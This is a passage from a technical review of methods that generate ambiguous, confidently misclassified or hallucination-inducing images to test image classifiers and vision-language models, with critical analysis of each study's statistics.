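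Booth and colleagues also failed to find ambiguous CLEVR scenes. Because the classifier's accuracy was so low, they suggest that it is probably overconfident. That may be true, but comparing its average confidence with its accuracy on the test images would give better evidence. The failure may also come from the renderer, which can't gradually turn a cube into a cylinder, so the classifier's confidence can jump across 0.5 without landing near it. Ties could still occur, because positions vary continuously and one object can partly hide another, but there are fewer ways for them to arise.

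### True ambiguity

When people look at a tie, they may see no ambiguity at all. Booth and colleagues say that their examples are ambiguous for the classifier and that a person could easily classify some of them. Weiss and colleagues reserve the term "true ambiguity" for inputs that could correctly belong to more than one class:

$$P(c \mid x) > 0 \quad \text{for more than one class } c$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the true probability that input *x* belongs to class *c*, regardless of any classifier's output. For simple tasks such as reading digits, the paper treats ambiguity in this sense as equivalent to ambiguity for people. Taken literally, the definition is very broad, because a "7" with a 1% chance of being a "1" would count as ambiguous.

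If some images could be either a "1" or a "7", a good classifier's boundary should run through them, since neither side is right for them. If part of the boundary runs through clear "7"s instead, the classifier mislabels the clear "7"s that lie between the boundary and the truly ambiguous images. It is therefore useful to find an image that people easily read as a "7" but the classifier scores equally as a "1" and a "7", because there are probably outright mistakes nearby. More training can't settle a truly ambiguous image, but Weiss and colleagues expect that training on images from the region around such a misplaced tie would improve the classifier.

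Weiss and colleagues examined how often uncertainty comes from true ambiguity. They ran an MNIST classifier on the 10,000 test images and calculated the entropy of its confidences, which is zero when one class has all the confidence and highest when all classes have equal shares. Of the 300 images with the highest entropy, they considered only 18 potentially ambiguous. Some of the other 282 weren't valid digits, and others were ordinary digits that the classifier couldn't classify confidently. The selection was subjective, as they acknowledge, and they used a single classifier. But even if they had missed as many ambiguous images as they found, only 12% of the 300 would have been truly ambiguous. The share could be different among images generated to produce tied confidences, but we shouldn't assume that most of them are truly ambiguous.

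### How far apart the two boundaries can be

In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) compared where people and classifiers switch from one answer to another. They used Stable Diffusion, which turns a text prompt into a list of numbers and generates a picture from those numbers. They mixed the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit" to make 300 pictures that ranged from 30% to 70% rabbit. People saw each picture for half a second and had to choose between duck and rabbit. The analysis includes 19 people and eight classifiers trained on ImageNet.

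People were evenly split between duck and rabbit when the mixture was 47% to 49% rabbit, depending on how strongly the prompt guided the generator. The classifiers were evenly split at lower proportions of rabbit, between 36% and 46%. At a medium guidance strength, the classifier ResNet-50 was evenly split at 42% rabbit. Judging from the average position and steepness of the human curves, a typical participant would call such a picture a rabbit only about one time in six.

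All eight classifiers erred in the same direction, so agreement among classifiers is not good evidence that an image is ambiguous. For elephants and rabbits, the classifiers were again further from the midpoint than people were, but by a smaller margin. The oldest network, AlexNet, favoured elephants, while the others favoured rabbits.

Part of the gap may come from how Hu and colleagues obtained a two-way answer from classifiers with a thousand classes. They averaged the probabilities of two duck classes, drake and red-breasted merganser, and of three rabbit classes, and compared the averages. A picture of another kind of duck could score low on both duck classes, which would make the classifier appear biased towards rabbits. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the gap comes from the classifiers' training or from peculiarities of the generated images.

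### Generating ambiguous images without the classifier

Ties found with a classifier can't serve as an independent collection of truly ambiguous images. AmbiGuess, the method that Weiss and colleagues developed, therefore generates images without using the classifier under test:

1. Choose two classes and train an autoencoder on those two alone, so that no third class can lie between them.
2. During training, use a discriminator to push the latent vectors of the two classes into separate clusters. In a two-dimensional latent space, the clusters could be bell curves centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with hardly anything around (0, 0).
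3. Divide the area between the clusters into a grid. Use the discriminator to estimate how likely the centre of each cell is to belong to either class, and discard cells where one class is clearly more likely.
4. Sample from the remaining cells, favouring those where a small step changes the picture a lot, so that the images are varied.
5. Label each image with the discriminator's two probabilities, scaled to sum to 1. For the test set, drop any image whose probabilities differ by more than 0.25, which leaves labels between 0.375 and 0.625.

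They trained 20 autoencoders for each pair of classes and discarded those that failed two checks. One check required the discriminator to give the correct class the higher probability for more than 90% of ordinary images. This process produced 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images for digits, and the same numbers for clothing.

The labels are least reliable between the clusters, where the method needs them. Training keeps this area almost empty, so the discriminator is trained on very few examples from it and has to extrapolate. A label of 0.5 for each of two classes means that the latent vector is midway between their clusters, but people might still read the picture as an obvious "0".

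Weiss and colleagues validated the images with classifiers of four architectures. "Top-pair accuracy" in the table is the share of ambiguous images for which the two intended classes had the two highest confidences.

| Classifier's training images | Top-pair accuracy, digits | Top-pair accuracy, clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and AmbiGuess images | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary images only | 0.32 | 0.14 |

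They rely mainly on the first row because its classifiers were familiar with this kind of image, so any remaining uncertainty should come from the ambiguity itself. But those classifiers were trained on 20,000 images made and labelled in the same way, so the high figures mainly show that the labels follow a consistent pattern that a network can learn. The second row is closer to an independent check, and there an ordinary digit classifier picked out the intended pair for only a third of the images. Either the images look too unfamiliar to that classifier or many of them aren't between the two digits, and these figures don't show which.

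Weiss and colleagues also looked through 300 random images from each test set. They considered only a few of the digits to be clearly unambiguous or invalid. One of these was a plain "0" with a barely visible line inside it, which the discriminator had apparently taken for a "1". Most pairs of clothing classes can't be ambiguous in reality, and the generator usually overlaid the two garments. They suggest an experiment with other people as future work but didn't run one. AmbiGuess doesn't depend on the classifier under test, but the only evidence that its images are ambiguous to people is its developers' own inspection.

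### What uncertainty detectors pick up

Weiss and colleagues used the images to test 16 detectors, which are meant to warn when a classifier is likely to be wrong. The table gives results for five of them on MNIST. Each number is the chance that the detector gives a higher uncertainty score to a random problem image than to a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The invalid images are pictures of clothing shown to a digit classifier.

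| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the confidences | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Entropy over 20 networks | 0.97 | not tested | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| MDSA | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| LSA | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

MDSA and LSA measure how unusual the network's internal activity is compared with its activity on training images. The autoencoder detector measures how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the image. These methods are good at recognising unfamiliar images, but MDSA and LSA usually gave ambiguous images lower scores than ordinary ones. The entropy of the confidences was excellent on ambiguous images and mediocre on everything else. No single detector was good at all four, and some results depended on the dataset. The autoencoder detected clothing among digits perfectly but did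 no better than guessing at detecting digits among clothing.

The classifiers had trained on AmbiGuess images, which helps explain the excellent results for entropy and the low scores from MDSA and LSA. A classifier without that training might do much worse. The experiment still suggests a way to sort the ties that Bayes-TrEx finds, which all have high entropy by design, so entropy can't separate the truly ambiguous ones from the rest. MDSA might be able to, because a high score would be a sign that the classifier is split because the image is unfamiliar. It wouldn't help with an ordinary "7" near a badly placed boundary, because such an image needn't look unfamiliar. Weiss and colleagues didn't test this use.

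### Asking people about boundary images

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human*, ran the human experiment that had been missing, though on images of their own. They trained five classifiers on MNIST, from a simple logistic regression to a vision transformer, and a diffusion model to generate digits. At each step of removing noise, they adjusted the image to reduce a loss. Half the images came from "uncertainty guidance", which steers one classifier towards an even split:

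$$\mathcal{L} = H(p, q)$$

*H* is the cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier's confidences *p* move away from the target *q*, such as 0.5 for "3" and 0.5 for "7". The other half came from "controversial guidance", which adds two such losses so that one classifier is confident in "3" and another in "7".

To avoid meaningless smudges, the researchers first asked 400 people whether generated images were digits and kept the answers of 276. They then trained a network to predict the share of people who would say yes. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the real answers, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This network helped guide the generator and filter its output. Images from uncertainty guidance needed a confidence above 0.4 for each of their top two digits. For controversial guidance, each classifier had to be more than 90% confident in its intended digit. For all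 images, the network also had to predict that more than half of people would see a digit.

Another 400 people then had to choose which of the ten digits they saw, with no time limit. Each person judged about 500 images, including ten ordinary MNIST digits as an attention check. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 people who got fewer than 70% of these right. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers on 19,943 images, which make up the variMNIST dataset.

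They sorted the images by how people's answers were distributed between the two intended digits:

| Outcome | Share of answers for the two digits together | Share for the less popular of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Success | at least 80% | at least 10% |
| Bias | at least 80% | below 10% |
| Failure | below 80% | any |

Successes and bias images made up nearly 80% of the total, so people usually saw at least one of the intended digits. Random answers would name one of those two digits only 20% of the time. But nearly everyone reads a bias image as the same digit, so a plain "3" would count as bias if the target was a tie between "3" and "7". Only the successes are therefore evidence that the same images confuse people and classifiers.

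How often that happens depends heavily on the digits. The success rate was above 35% for the best pairs, which included "1" and "7", "1" and "2", and "4" and "9", but below 3% for "1" and "8", "2" and "9", and "7" and "8". An image on a classifier's boundary between "4" and "9" has a reasonable chance of confusing people too, whereas one between "7" and "8" almost never confuses them. Since even the best pairs had rates in this range, bias probably accounts for more than half of the 80%. These images had already passed a filter for looking like digits, so unfiltered ties would probably have lower success rates.

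Images from uncertainty guidance, the half of the dataset that most resembles the Bayes-TrEx ties, had a lower success rate than images from controversial guidance. Both classifiers that guided a controversial image were confident about it, so it was not a tie for either. When two classifiers disagreed, people tended to side with the convolutional networks, choosing the digit that VGG or CORnet had been steered towards nearly 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for logistic regression.

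Each image got only about six answers, so the sorting is rough. Five "3"s and one "5" count as success, so one mistaken answer can move an image from bias to success. If 5% of people would read an image as a "5" and the rest as a "3", it should count as bias, but six answers will include at least one "5" about 26% of the time. An image that 20% of people would read as a "5" is just as likely to get no "5"s and be wrongly counted as bias. These errors matter less for averages over thousands of images than for any single image.

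Slips can't explain all the disagreement. People also took longer over images on which answers varied more (the rank correlation was 0.55), which suggests that they found those images difficult. But disagreement also depends on how each person reads an image. If three people answer "3" and three answer "5", all six may be unsure, or each may be quite certain of their own answer.

### Uncertainty in the network and disagreement among people

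Wei and colleagues also compared the entropy of a network's confidences with the entropy of people's answers, image by image. For VGG, the rank correlation was 0.08, so the network's uncertainty about one of these images hardly predicted whether people would disagree about it.

The way the images were selected probably lowered this correlation. About 2,000 were chosen because VGG split its probability between two digits, and about 4,000 because VGG was highly confident while another classifier gave a different answer. People disagreed more about the second group, the controversial images, so the set included many images with low uncertainty for VGG and a lot of disagreement among people. The correlation could be higher on ordinary handwriting. The result is still a warning for anyone who generates images at a chosen confidence, because that also selects images by the network's output.

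They then continued training the network on a mixture of MNIST and people's answers to variMNIST, with a fifth of the data set aside for validation, and the correlation rose to 0.74. People's disagreement therefore follows visible features of the images, and a network of this kind can learn to predict it. The network's uncertainty had to be changed by this training before it resembled people's, so the improvement doesn't make the original boundary more human. After the training, a tie would be much better evidence that people would disagree, at least for images like those in variMNIST.

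Training on the answers also improved the networks' predictions of what people would say by about 20 percentage points. A further round of training for each participant added about 5 points and improved predictions for 241 of the 246 participants. In a follow-up with 18 people in a laboratory, Wei and colleagues used these personal networks to make images that two particular people should read differently. Compared with variMNIST, the share of images that split a pair between the two intended digits rose by only 3 points. Among the images that split them, the share in which each person gave the predicted answer rose by 12 points. Whether an image is ambiguous therefore depends somewhat on the reader, even for digits.

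### Facial expressions

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, applied the same approach to faces, using six emotions such as anger and fear. They generated faces on which a classifier responded strongly to two emotions, showed each for a fifth of a second, and asked people to name the emotion. They kept data from 66 of 100 participants, who gave 22,450 answers on 1,678 images, or about 13 per image. An image counted as a success if more than 60% of its answers named either of the two intended emotions and more than 25% named the less popular of the two.

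Success and bias again made up nearly 80%, although the 60% threshold is easier to reach than the 80% threshold for digits. Random answers would already give two of the six emotions a third of the total. For one network, the rank correlation with people's disagreement rose from 0.26 to 0.85 after training on their answers. The measure of disagreement is more reliable than for digits because each image has more answers. But people also disagree about the emotions in real photographs, especially after such a short look, so some of the disagreement would probably occur even with faces far from a classifier's boundary.

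## Confidently wrong examples

A system can pass low-confidence cases to a person, but this safeguard misses mistakes made at high confidence, so developers have to look for those deliberately. Asking Bayes-TrEx for images that the classifier labels "8" with a confidence of 1 doesn't find them, because almost every image that matches is a real "8". Booth and colleagues tried this for all the digit and clothing classes, and the images they display contain no mistakes.

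### Leaving out a class

The method removes a class from the data distribution, then samples inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to that class. The formula for high confidence in the class stays the same, but the generator no longer produces that class.

For digits and clothing, they trained a GAN for each class on images of the other nine. For CLEVR scenes, they changed the prior, for example by leaving cubes out of the list of shapes. If the classifier then detects the missing class or shape with a confidence near 1, it should be a mistake, so nobody has to label the sample.

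The removed class is certain to be absent from rendered scenes, but only likely to be absent from a GAN's images. A GAN could combine familiar strokes into an "8", or learn the shape from a few mislabelled "8"s in its training data. The GANs trained without one digit had FIDs between 11.64 and 13.57, compared with 11.83 for the GAN trained on all ten. Leaving out a digit therefore barely affected image quality, but FID would not detect an occasional "8".

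Even if a GAN rarely leaks images of the excluded class, they can make up a large share of the samples. Suppose that a GAN trained without "8"s still produces a legible "8" once in 10,000 images, and that it equally often produces another digit that the classifier confidently labels "8". The sampler favours any image that the classifier confidently labels "8", so half of its samples would be real "8"s. If ε is the rate of leaked images and *m* is the rate of confident mistakes, the share of genuine mistakes among the samples is $m/(m + \varepsilon)$. A better classifier has a smaller *m*, so the same leak rate leaves a smaller share of genuine mistakes.

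The premise is harder to satisfy with photographs, because a label usually names only one of the things in view. *Advancing Image Classification with Discrete Diffusion Classification Modeling* (2025) shows an ImageNet photograph labelled "spider web" that a ResNet-50 classifier classifies as "car mirror" with nearly 100% confidence. This is a mistake according to the label, but the photograph does contain a car mirror. A generator trained on ImageNet without the images labelled "car mirror" could therefore still produce car mirrors.

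### How closely the samples matched

The digit runs all came close to the target, with mean confidences from 0.953 for false "1"s to 0.990 for false "5"s. Clothing and CLEVR were less consistent:

| Class removed and then requested | Mean confidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle boot | 0.971 | 0.027 |
| Pullover | 0.886 | 0.027 |
| Trousers | no successful sample | |
| One cylinder | 0.972 | 0.021 |
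| One cube | 0.929 | 0.062 |
| One sphere | 0.843 | 0.266 |
| Two cylinders | 0.545 | 0.230 |

The pullover run had a low mean but a narrow spread, so its chain seems to have settled. At σ = 0.05, an image with a confidence of 0.95 gets about eight times the weight of one at 0.886, so either images at 0.95 were more than eight times rarer under the GAN or the chain couldn't reach them.

The wide spread for one sphere looks like the result of a single failed run. Booth and colleagues averaged over ten runs. Nine runs at a confidence of about 0.93 and one stuck near 0.05 would give almost exactly the reported mean and standard deviation. If one run did fail, the method usually found examples where the classifier confidently detected a sphere that wasn't there.

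The two-cylinder chains probably stopped too early, but Booth and colleagues still obtained some scenes without cylinders that the classifier labelled with high confidence as containing two. The CLEVR test set contains no such mistakes at a confidence of 85% or more.

The trousers run is harder to interpret. No other garment in the dataset has two separate legs, so this classifier may not confidently mistake anything for trousers. Alternatively, the sampler may have failed to find such images. Generating a million images from the same GAN and checking the highest confidence in "trousers" would help decide between the two.

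### Mistaken digits and clothes

Most of the false "0"s were "6"s, and the false "1"s were thin "8"s. The false "2"s were "0"s, and the false "4"s were particular styles of "6" and "9". Booth and colleagues find these mistakes intuitive, since a person might make them too. That is plausible for an "8" so thin that its loops have nearly closed, but less so for a "0" taken for a "2". The false "2"s may all be "0"s because the classifier rarely mistakes other digits for a "2", or because the sampling chain never left the "0"s.

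Most clothing mistakes were between similar garments, such as sneakers and ankle boots. The exception was chunky shoes, which the classifier often mistook for bags. In a greyscale picture 28 pixels wide, a bulky shoe may have much the same outline as a bag. If the outline is the cause, making the shoe slimmer while keeping its other features should lower the classifier's confidence in "bag".

### Removing an object from the scene

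Booth and colleagues could test such explanations with CLEVR because its renderer can redraw a scene without one of its objects. They first used SmoothGrad, which calculates how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the classifier's output and averages this over several noisy copies of the image. They used the resulting saliency map to identify a suspect object, then removed it from the scene.

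| | False sphere | False cube |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in the scene | cylinders and cubes only | three cylinders and two spheres |
| Confidence at first | 97.1% in one sphere | 93.5% in one cube |
| Object removed | small red cylinder | red metal cylinder at the front |
| Confidence afterwards | 0.1% | 29.0% |
| Fall in the odds | about 33,000-fold | about 35-fold |

The odds in the last row are the confidence divided by one minus the confidence. They show a much larger difference between the two cases than the percentages do. In the first scene, the classifier's confidence in a sphere depended almost entirely on the small red cylinder. In the second, the red cylinder was the main cause of the confidence in a cube, but 29% is still high for a scene without a cube, so something else must contribute. Removing two objects at a time might reveal what it is.

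A saliency map alone is weaker evidence than removing the object, because every map has a brightest region, even when no single object is responsible for the answer. Booth and colleagues themselves warn that such explanation methods can mislead. Removing the object tests the explanation. If the confidence in a sphere had stayed at 97% without the red cylinder, the map would have been wrong about the cause.

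SmoothGrad measures how tiny changes to the existing picture affect the classifier's output, whereas removing an object shows what the classifier does without it. If a scene contained two cylinders that each looked enough like a sphere, the SmoothGrad map could highlight both, yet removing either one might change the output very little.

For the false cube, Booth and colleagues also removed each of the other objects in turn. Each of these removals had a smaller effect than removing the red cylinder, so the classifier's confidence would not have collapsed after just any change to the scene.

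Removal identifies the object but not the property that caused the mistake. Removing the cylinder also removes its colour, shine, shadow and reflections, and reveals whatever was behind it. The same renderer could change one property at a time, for example by giving the cylinder a matte surface but keeping its shape and position. If the classifier's confidence that the scene contains a cube then fell, the shine would be a likely cause.

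Photographs have no scene graph to edit, so *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an image-editing model that follows written instructions. An AI agent looks at the 15 ImageNet images with the highest scores for a classifier, suggests what the classifier might depend on, edits one aspect of a picture and measures how the score changes. However, the editing model may also change parts of the picture that it was supposed to leave alone.

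### Classes that were missing from training

The mistakes so far involve objects that the classifier saw in training, but Booth and colleagues also tested unfamiliar ones. They added cones to the CLEVR shapes, removed cubes, and sampled scenes in which the classifier was confident of seeing one cube. Its mean confidence was 0.983, compared with 0.929 without cones. When they removed spheres or cylinders instead of cubes, its mean confidence was 0.969 for one sphere and 0.959 for one cylinder. They also found scenes without cubes in which its mean confidence of seeing five cubes was 0.921, though this took 1,500 samples instead of the usual 500.

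A saliency map indicated that the classifier was mistaking the cones for cubes. All but one of the scenes that Booth and colleagues display contain a cone, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If a scene has five objects and each is equally likely to be a cone, a sphere or a cylinder, 87% of random scenes contain a cone. Replacing each cone with a familiar shape and measuring the classifier's confidence again would give better evidence.

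Booth and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9, and a GAN on the other five digits. For clothing, they trained the classifier on pullovers, dresses, sandals, shirts and ankle boots, and the GAN on the remaining classes. Both classifiers labelled some unfamiliar images with very high confidence, with means from 0.976 to 0.995. Booth and colleagues saw little sense in the digit matches, probably because the digits have distinct shapes. Some of the clothing matches were predictable, such as sneakers labelled as sandals or ankle boots, but the classifier also confidently mistook various bags for sandals, shirts and ankle boots.

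The correct answer for a scene with a cone and no cubes is that it contains no cubes, but the clothing classifier has no correct label to choose for a bag. Its error is therefore its high confidence rather than its choice of "ankle boot".

Booth and colleagues point out that the test set doesn't reveal this mistake, since its confusion matrix shows no bags classified as ankle boots. However, the matrix appears to describe their ordinary classifier, which was trained on bags, so it provides little evidence about a classifier trained without them. For a fair comparison, they could have run the five-class classifier on the bags in the test set, which would also show how often it is confidently wrong about them.

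The frequency matters because a search for confident mistakes will return them even if they are rare. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) describes a similar experiment without such a search. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without trucks was rarely overconfident in a wrong class when shown trucks. This result and those for bags and cones could both hold for the same classifier.

### From house numbers to handwriting

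Booth and colleagues also compared two classifiers on MNIST to study what happens when the type of image changes but the classes stay the same. The baseline had trained only on labelled photographs of house numbers. The other had also trained on unlabelled handwritten digits, using adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA). ADDA adjusts the network until a discriminator can't distinguish the network's internal features for house numbers from those for handwritten digits. This raised accuracy on MNIST from 61% to 71%.

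They then used a GAN trained on MNIST to sample images that each classifier assigned with high confidence to each of the ten digits. For each classifier, they labelled ten images per digit by hand. The baseline classified 80% of its 100 images correctly, and ADDA 72%. Booth and colleagues conclude that ADDA is more overconfident than the baseline, and warn against deploying such models without further checks.

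The difference of 8 percentage points is weak evidence for that conclusion. Even if all the images were independent, two equally accurate classifiers would differ by at least this much about 19% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.19). The 95% confidence interval runs from ADDA being 4 points more accurate to 20 points less accurate. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points would have required about 440 labelled images per classifier.

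The images probably weren't independent, either. Every displayed image that ADDA confidently classifies as a "1" is actually a "0". If this was also true of the ten hand-labelled images for that digit, they account for 10 of ADDA's 28 mistakes, and its accuracy on the other nine digits was 80%, the same as the baseline's accuracy on all ten digits. Ten similar images from one part of the latent space may amount to a single finding about how ADDA classifies certain "0"s.

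Sampling each digit equally also affects the average. If ADDA rarely predicts "1" with high confidence, its mistakes on those predictions make up a tenth of the sample but only a small part of its confident predictions in practice. So accuracy over all confident predictions could be higher or lower than 72%.

One classifier can be more accurate than another overall but less accurate when it is highly confident. Suppose the baseline is highly confident on 30% of images, and is right on 80% of those and 53% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 61%. If ADDA is highly confident on 80% of images, and is right on 72% of those and 67% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 71%. Sampling at a fixed confidence doesn't show how often each classifier is highly confident, so we can't tell from it whether anything like this happened.

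Both classifiers seem badly overconfident on these images. Their mean confidences were above 0.99, so a calibrated classifier would make about one mistake in 100 images, but according to the hand labels they made 20 and 28. The experiment doesn't establish that ADDA is worse.

A more direct comparison would run both classifiers on MNIST's 10,000 labelled test images and count how many of each classifier's predictions with confidence above 0.95 are right. With 3,000 such predictions from each classifier, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 1 percentage point. This would need no generator, and each digit would be weighted by its frequency in the test set.

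### Diffusion models and ImageNet classifiers

Bayes-TrEx depends on generators with a handful of latent numbers, which can't produce detailed photographs. Researchers have since used diffusion models to look for mistakes by larger classifiers. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, present a method called RiskyDiff. It relies on CLIP, a network that converts pictures and phrases into comparable lists of numbers, called embeddings. To find images of a class *y* that a classifier gets wrong, RiskyDiff works as follows:

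1. Convert the validation photographs of the class into CLIP embeddings and fit a Gaussian distribution to them.
2. Draw new embeddings from this distribution, and keep those for which a small network predicts a mistake by the classifier.
3. Give the diffusion model one of these embeddings together with the name of the class.
4. At each denoising step, estimate the finished image $\hat x$ and adjust the noise to increase

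$$S = \ell(f(\hat x), y) + \lambda\, h(\hat x) \cdot y_{\text{text}}$$

The first term is the classifier's loss, which grows as its confidence in the correct class falls. The second measures how well the image's CLIP embedding $h(\hat x)$ matches the embedding of the class name, and is meant to keep the object recognisable.

Yu and colleagues generated 20 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested four classifiers on them. The classifiers got between 68.2% and 71.5% of the images wrong, compared with between 51.2% and 68.9% for AdvDiffuser, an earlier method. Many of the mistakes made visual sense. For example, one gorilla's face was lit so that it resembled a black-and-white colobus monkey.

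These error rates also depend on the strength of the guidance. On NICO++, a dataset of 60 classes in different surroundings, ResNet-50 got 6.9% of the images wrong with the weakest guidance, 40.2% at the chosen setting and 73.8% with the strongest. At more than twice the chosen strength, many more images stopped looking like the intended class. The method's error rate therefore doesn't estimate how often the classifier fails, and part of it may come from images that no longer show the intended class.

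Generated images can also cause mistakes because they differ from the classifier's training photographs. *CNS-Bench* (2025) notes that images from Stable Diffusion differ enough from ImageNet to lower accuracy significantly. However, this doesn't seem to explain the result on NICO++. ResNet-50 got about 17% of real photographs wrong but only 6.9% of weakly guided images, so the stronger guidance must have caused most of the additional mistakes.

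Yu and colleagues don't report the classifiers' confidence in their wrong answers. The first term of the score rewards low confidence in the correct class, regardless of where the rest of the probability goes. An image counts as a mistake whether the classifier spreads its probability over a dozen wrong classes or puts 0.99 on one. To search for confident mistakes, one could replace the first term with the Bayes-TrEx likelihood for a chosen wrong class.

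Images made for one classifier often fooled others. Those made for ResNet-50 caused error rates between 39.0% and 42.6% in the other three ImageNet classifiers. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) uses this effect by finding hard images with ResNet-50, a fairly weak classifier, and testing eight stronger models on them.

Retraining on the generated images also improved accuracy, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that the images still show the intended classes. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 79.7%. But adding images from the same diffusion model without searching for mistakes raised it to 79.4%, so most of this gain came from more training images. The search helped more on PACS, a dataset of images in several artistic styles. Accuracy on styles absent from training rose from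 77.7% to 81.4%, whereas images generated without the search reduced it to 74.4%.

In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) search for images that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class, which is closer to what Bayes-TrEx does. Their method, HyNeA, attaches a trainable network to a diffusion model and adjusts it separately for each image. The loss combines the distance from the original image with the classifier's cross-entropy for the chosen class. They made 100 images for each of three ImageNet classifiers, including the vision transformer ViT-L-16, and all 300 caused a mistake. In a sample of 20 images, people judged that the original object was still present 79% of the time on average.

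The search needed only 17 to 25 runs of the classifier per image on average, but it stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed, so many of the mistakes may be at moderate confidence. Continuing until the wrong class reached a confidence of, say, 0.95 would show how many of these images can become confident mistakes before the object itself changes.

### Asking about objects that are not there

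The closest recent counterpart to removing a class tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for pictures in which such a model reports an object that isn't there. They asked questions such as "Can you see a dining table in this image?" and optimised the input *C* of a fast diffusion model to minimise

$$L(C) = -\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{yes}) - \log\left(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object})\right)$$

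The first term rewards confidence in "yes". The second penalises images in which a separate object detector finds the object. Without this penalty, the simplest way to get a "yes" would be to draw a dining table. In Bayes-TrEx, the generator is supposed to be unable to produce the removed class, whereas here it can still produce the object, but the penalty discourages this.

Augustin and colleagues then used each generated image to search for similar real photographs in ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of images from the web. They kept the photographs that got a "yes" even though the detector's confidence that the object was present was below 0.1. For each of these, they retrieved up to 50 similar photographs and tested them the same way. Because the final examples are real photographs, artefacts of the diffusion model can't have caused the mistakes.

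They did this for 380 kinds of object with PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. The method and a simpler search that started from written descriptions together found more than 950,000 images. For PaliGemma, the optimised pictures led to 221,700 of these images and the descriptions led to 99,300. Some of the mistakes would have been hard to guess, such as reporting a leopard in photographs of beads or a sausage in photographs of baobab trees.

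To check the detector, Augustin and colleagues looked at ten photographs for each of the 380 objects. The object was actually present in 5.2% of the photographs and the answer was debatable in 7.8%, which leaves 87% as clear mistakes. They applied the same check to POPE, an established benchmark for this problem. Of 137 PaliGemma answers counted as mistakes on POPE, the object was present in 25.5% and the answer was debatable in 22.6%.

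The optimisation pushes up the probability of "yes", but a real photograph counts whenever the model answers "yes", so not all of these mistakes are confident. PaliGemma's answers also depended on the wording of the question. It still answered "yes" for 71.6% of the images on average over 11 versions, but for only 31% when asked "Is the object in the image?", which is close to a question it had trained on.

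## Whether a generated input has a right answer

Unlike a test-set image, a generated image has no label to check the classifier's answer against. Testers usually start from an image whose class they know, alter it, and assume that the class stays the same. If the alteration turned a "5" into a "6", a classifier that answers "6" is right, so the tester has not found an error.

### Realism, validity and the intended class

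Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently assign it one of the classifier's labels. They distinguish validity from realism. A digitally altered dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. A photograph of a car is realistic but invalid for an animal classifier.

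A valid image may no longer belong to the class the tester intended. Suppose a tester alters a "5" until the classifier answers "6". If the result is an oddly shaded "5", the classifier is wrong. If it is a clear "6", the image is realistic and valid, and the classifier is right. If it is a smudge, no digit is the right answer, and the tester can fault the classifier only for being highly confident.

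Taken literally, the definition also makes truly ambiguous images invalid, because nobody can label them confidently. The definition is therefore better suited to showing that a classifier made a mistake than to finding ambiguous images.

### Why a search changes the object

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, use a genetic search that tries to minimise

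$$F(x) = p_e(x) - \max_{i \neq e} p_i(x)$$

where *e* is the expected class and $p_i$ is the classifier's confidence in class *i*. For a clear "5", *F* starts near 1. It reaches 0 when another digit ties with "5", and the search stops once it is negative.

The formula doesn't depend on what the picture shows. The search can lower *F* by exploiting a weakness in the classifier, or by gradually drawing a "6", which works on any classifier that recognises "6"s. If a classifier agreed with people about every valid image, every successful search would end in an image of a different object or an invalid image, so we should expect a larger share of false alarms with better classifiers. Riccio and Tonella had seen a similar pattern in earlier work, where images that misled a good classifier were more likely to be invalid than images that misled a poor one.

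The search also doubles the size of its random changes whenever the best score stays the same from one round to the next, and returns to the original size once the score moves again. A "5" that the classifier recognises reliably therefore gets larger and larger changes, which are more likely to turn it into something else.

### What 220 people saw

Riccio and Tonella tested five generators on handwritten digits from MNIST, photographed house numbers from SVHN, and ImageNet photographs. Each generator made 100 images meant to show a "5" for each of the two digit tasks, and 20 ImageNet images meant to show pizza. The classifier assigned every image a class other than the intended one. Two people then looked at each image and either chose a class or said that it showed none of them. Riccio and Tonella excluded images when the two people disagreed about validity.

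The first number in each cell is the percentage of the remaining images that people considered valid. The second is the percentage of those valid images that still belonged to the intended class.

| Tool | What it changes | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels, by adding patches or changing brightness | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by adding slight noise | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
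| Sinvad | Latent vector | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of the generator | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Curves of a vector drawing | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

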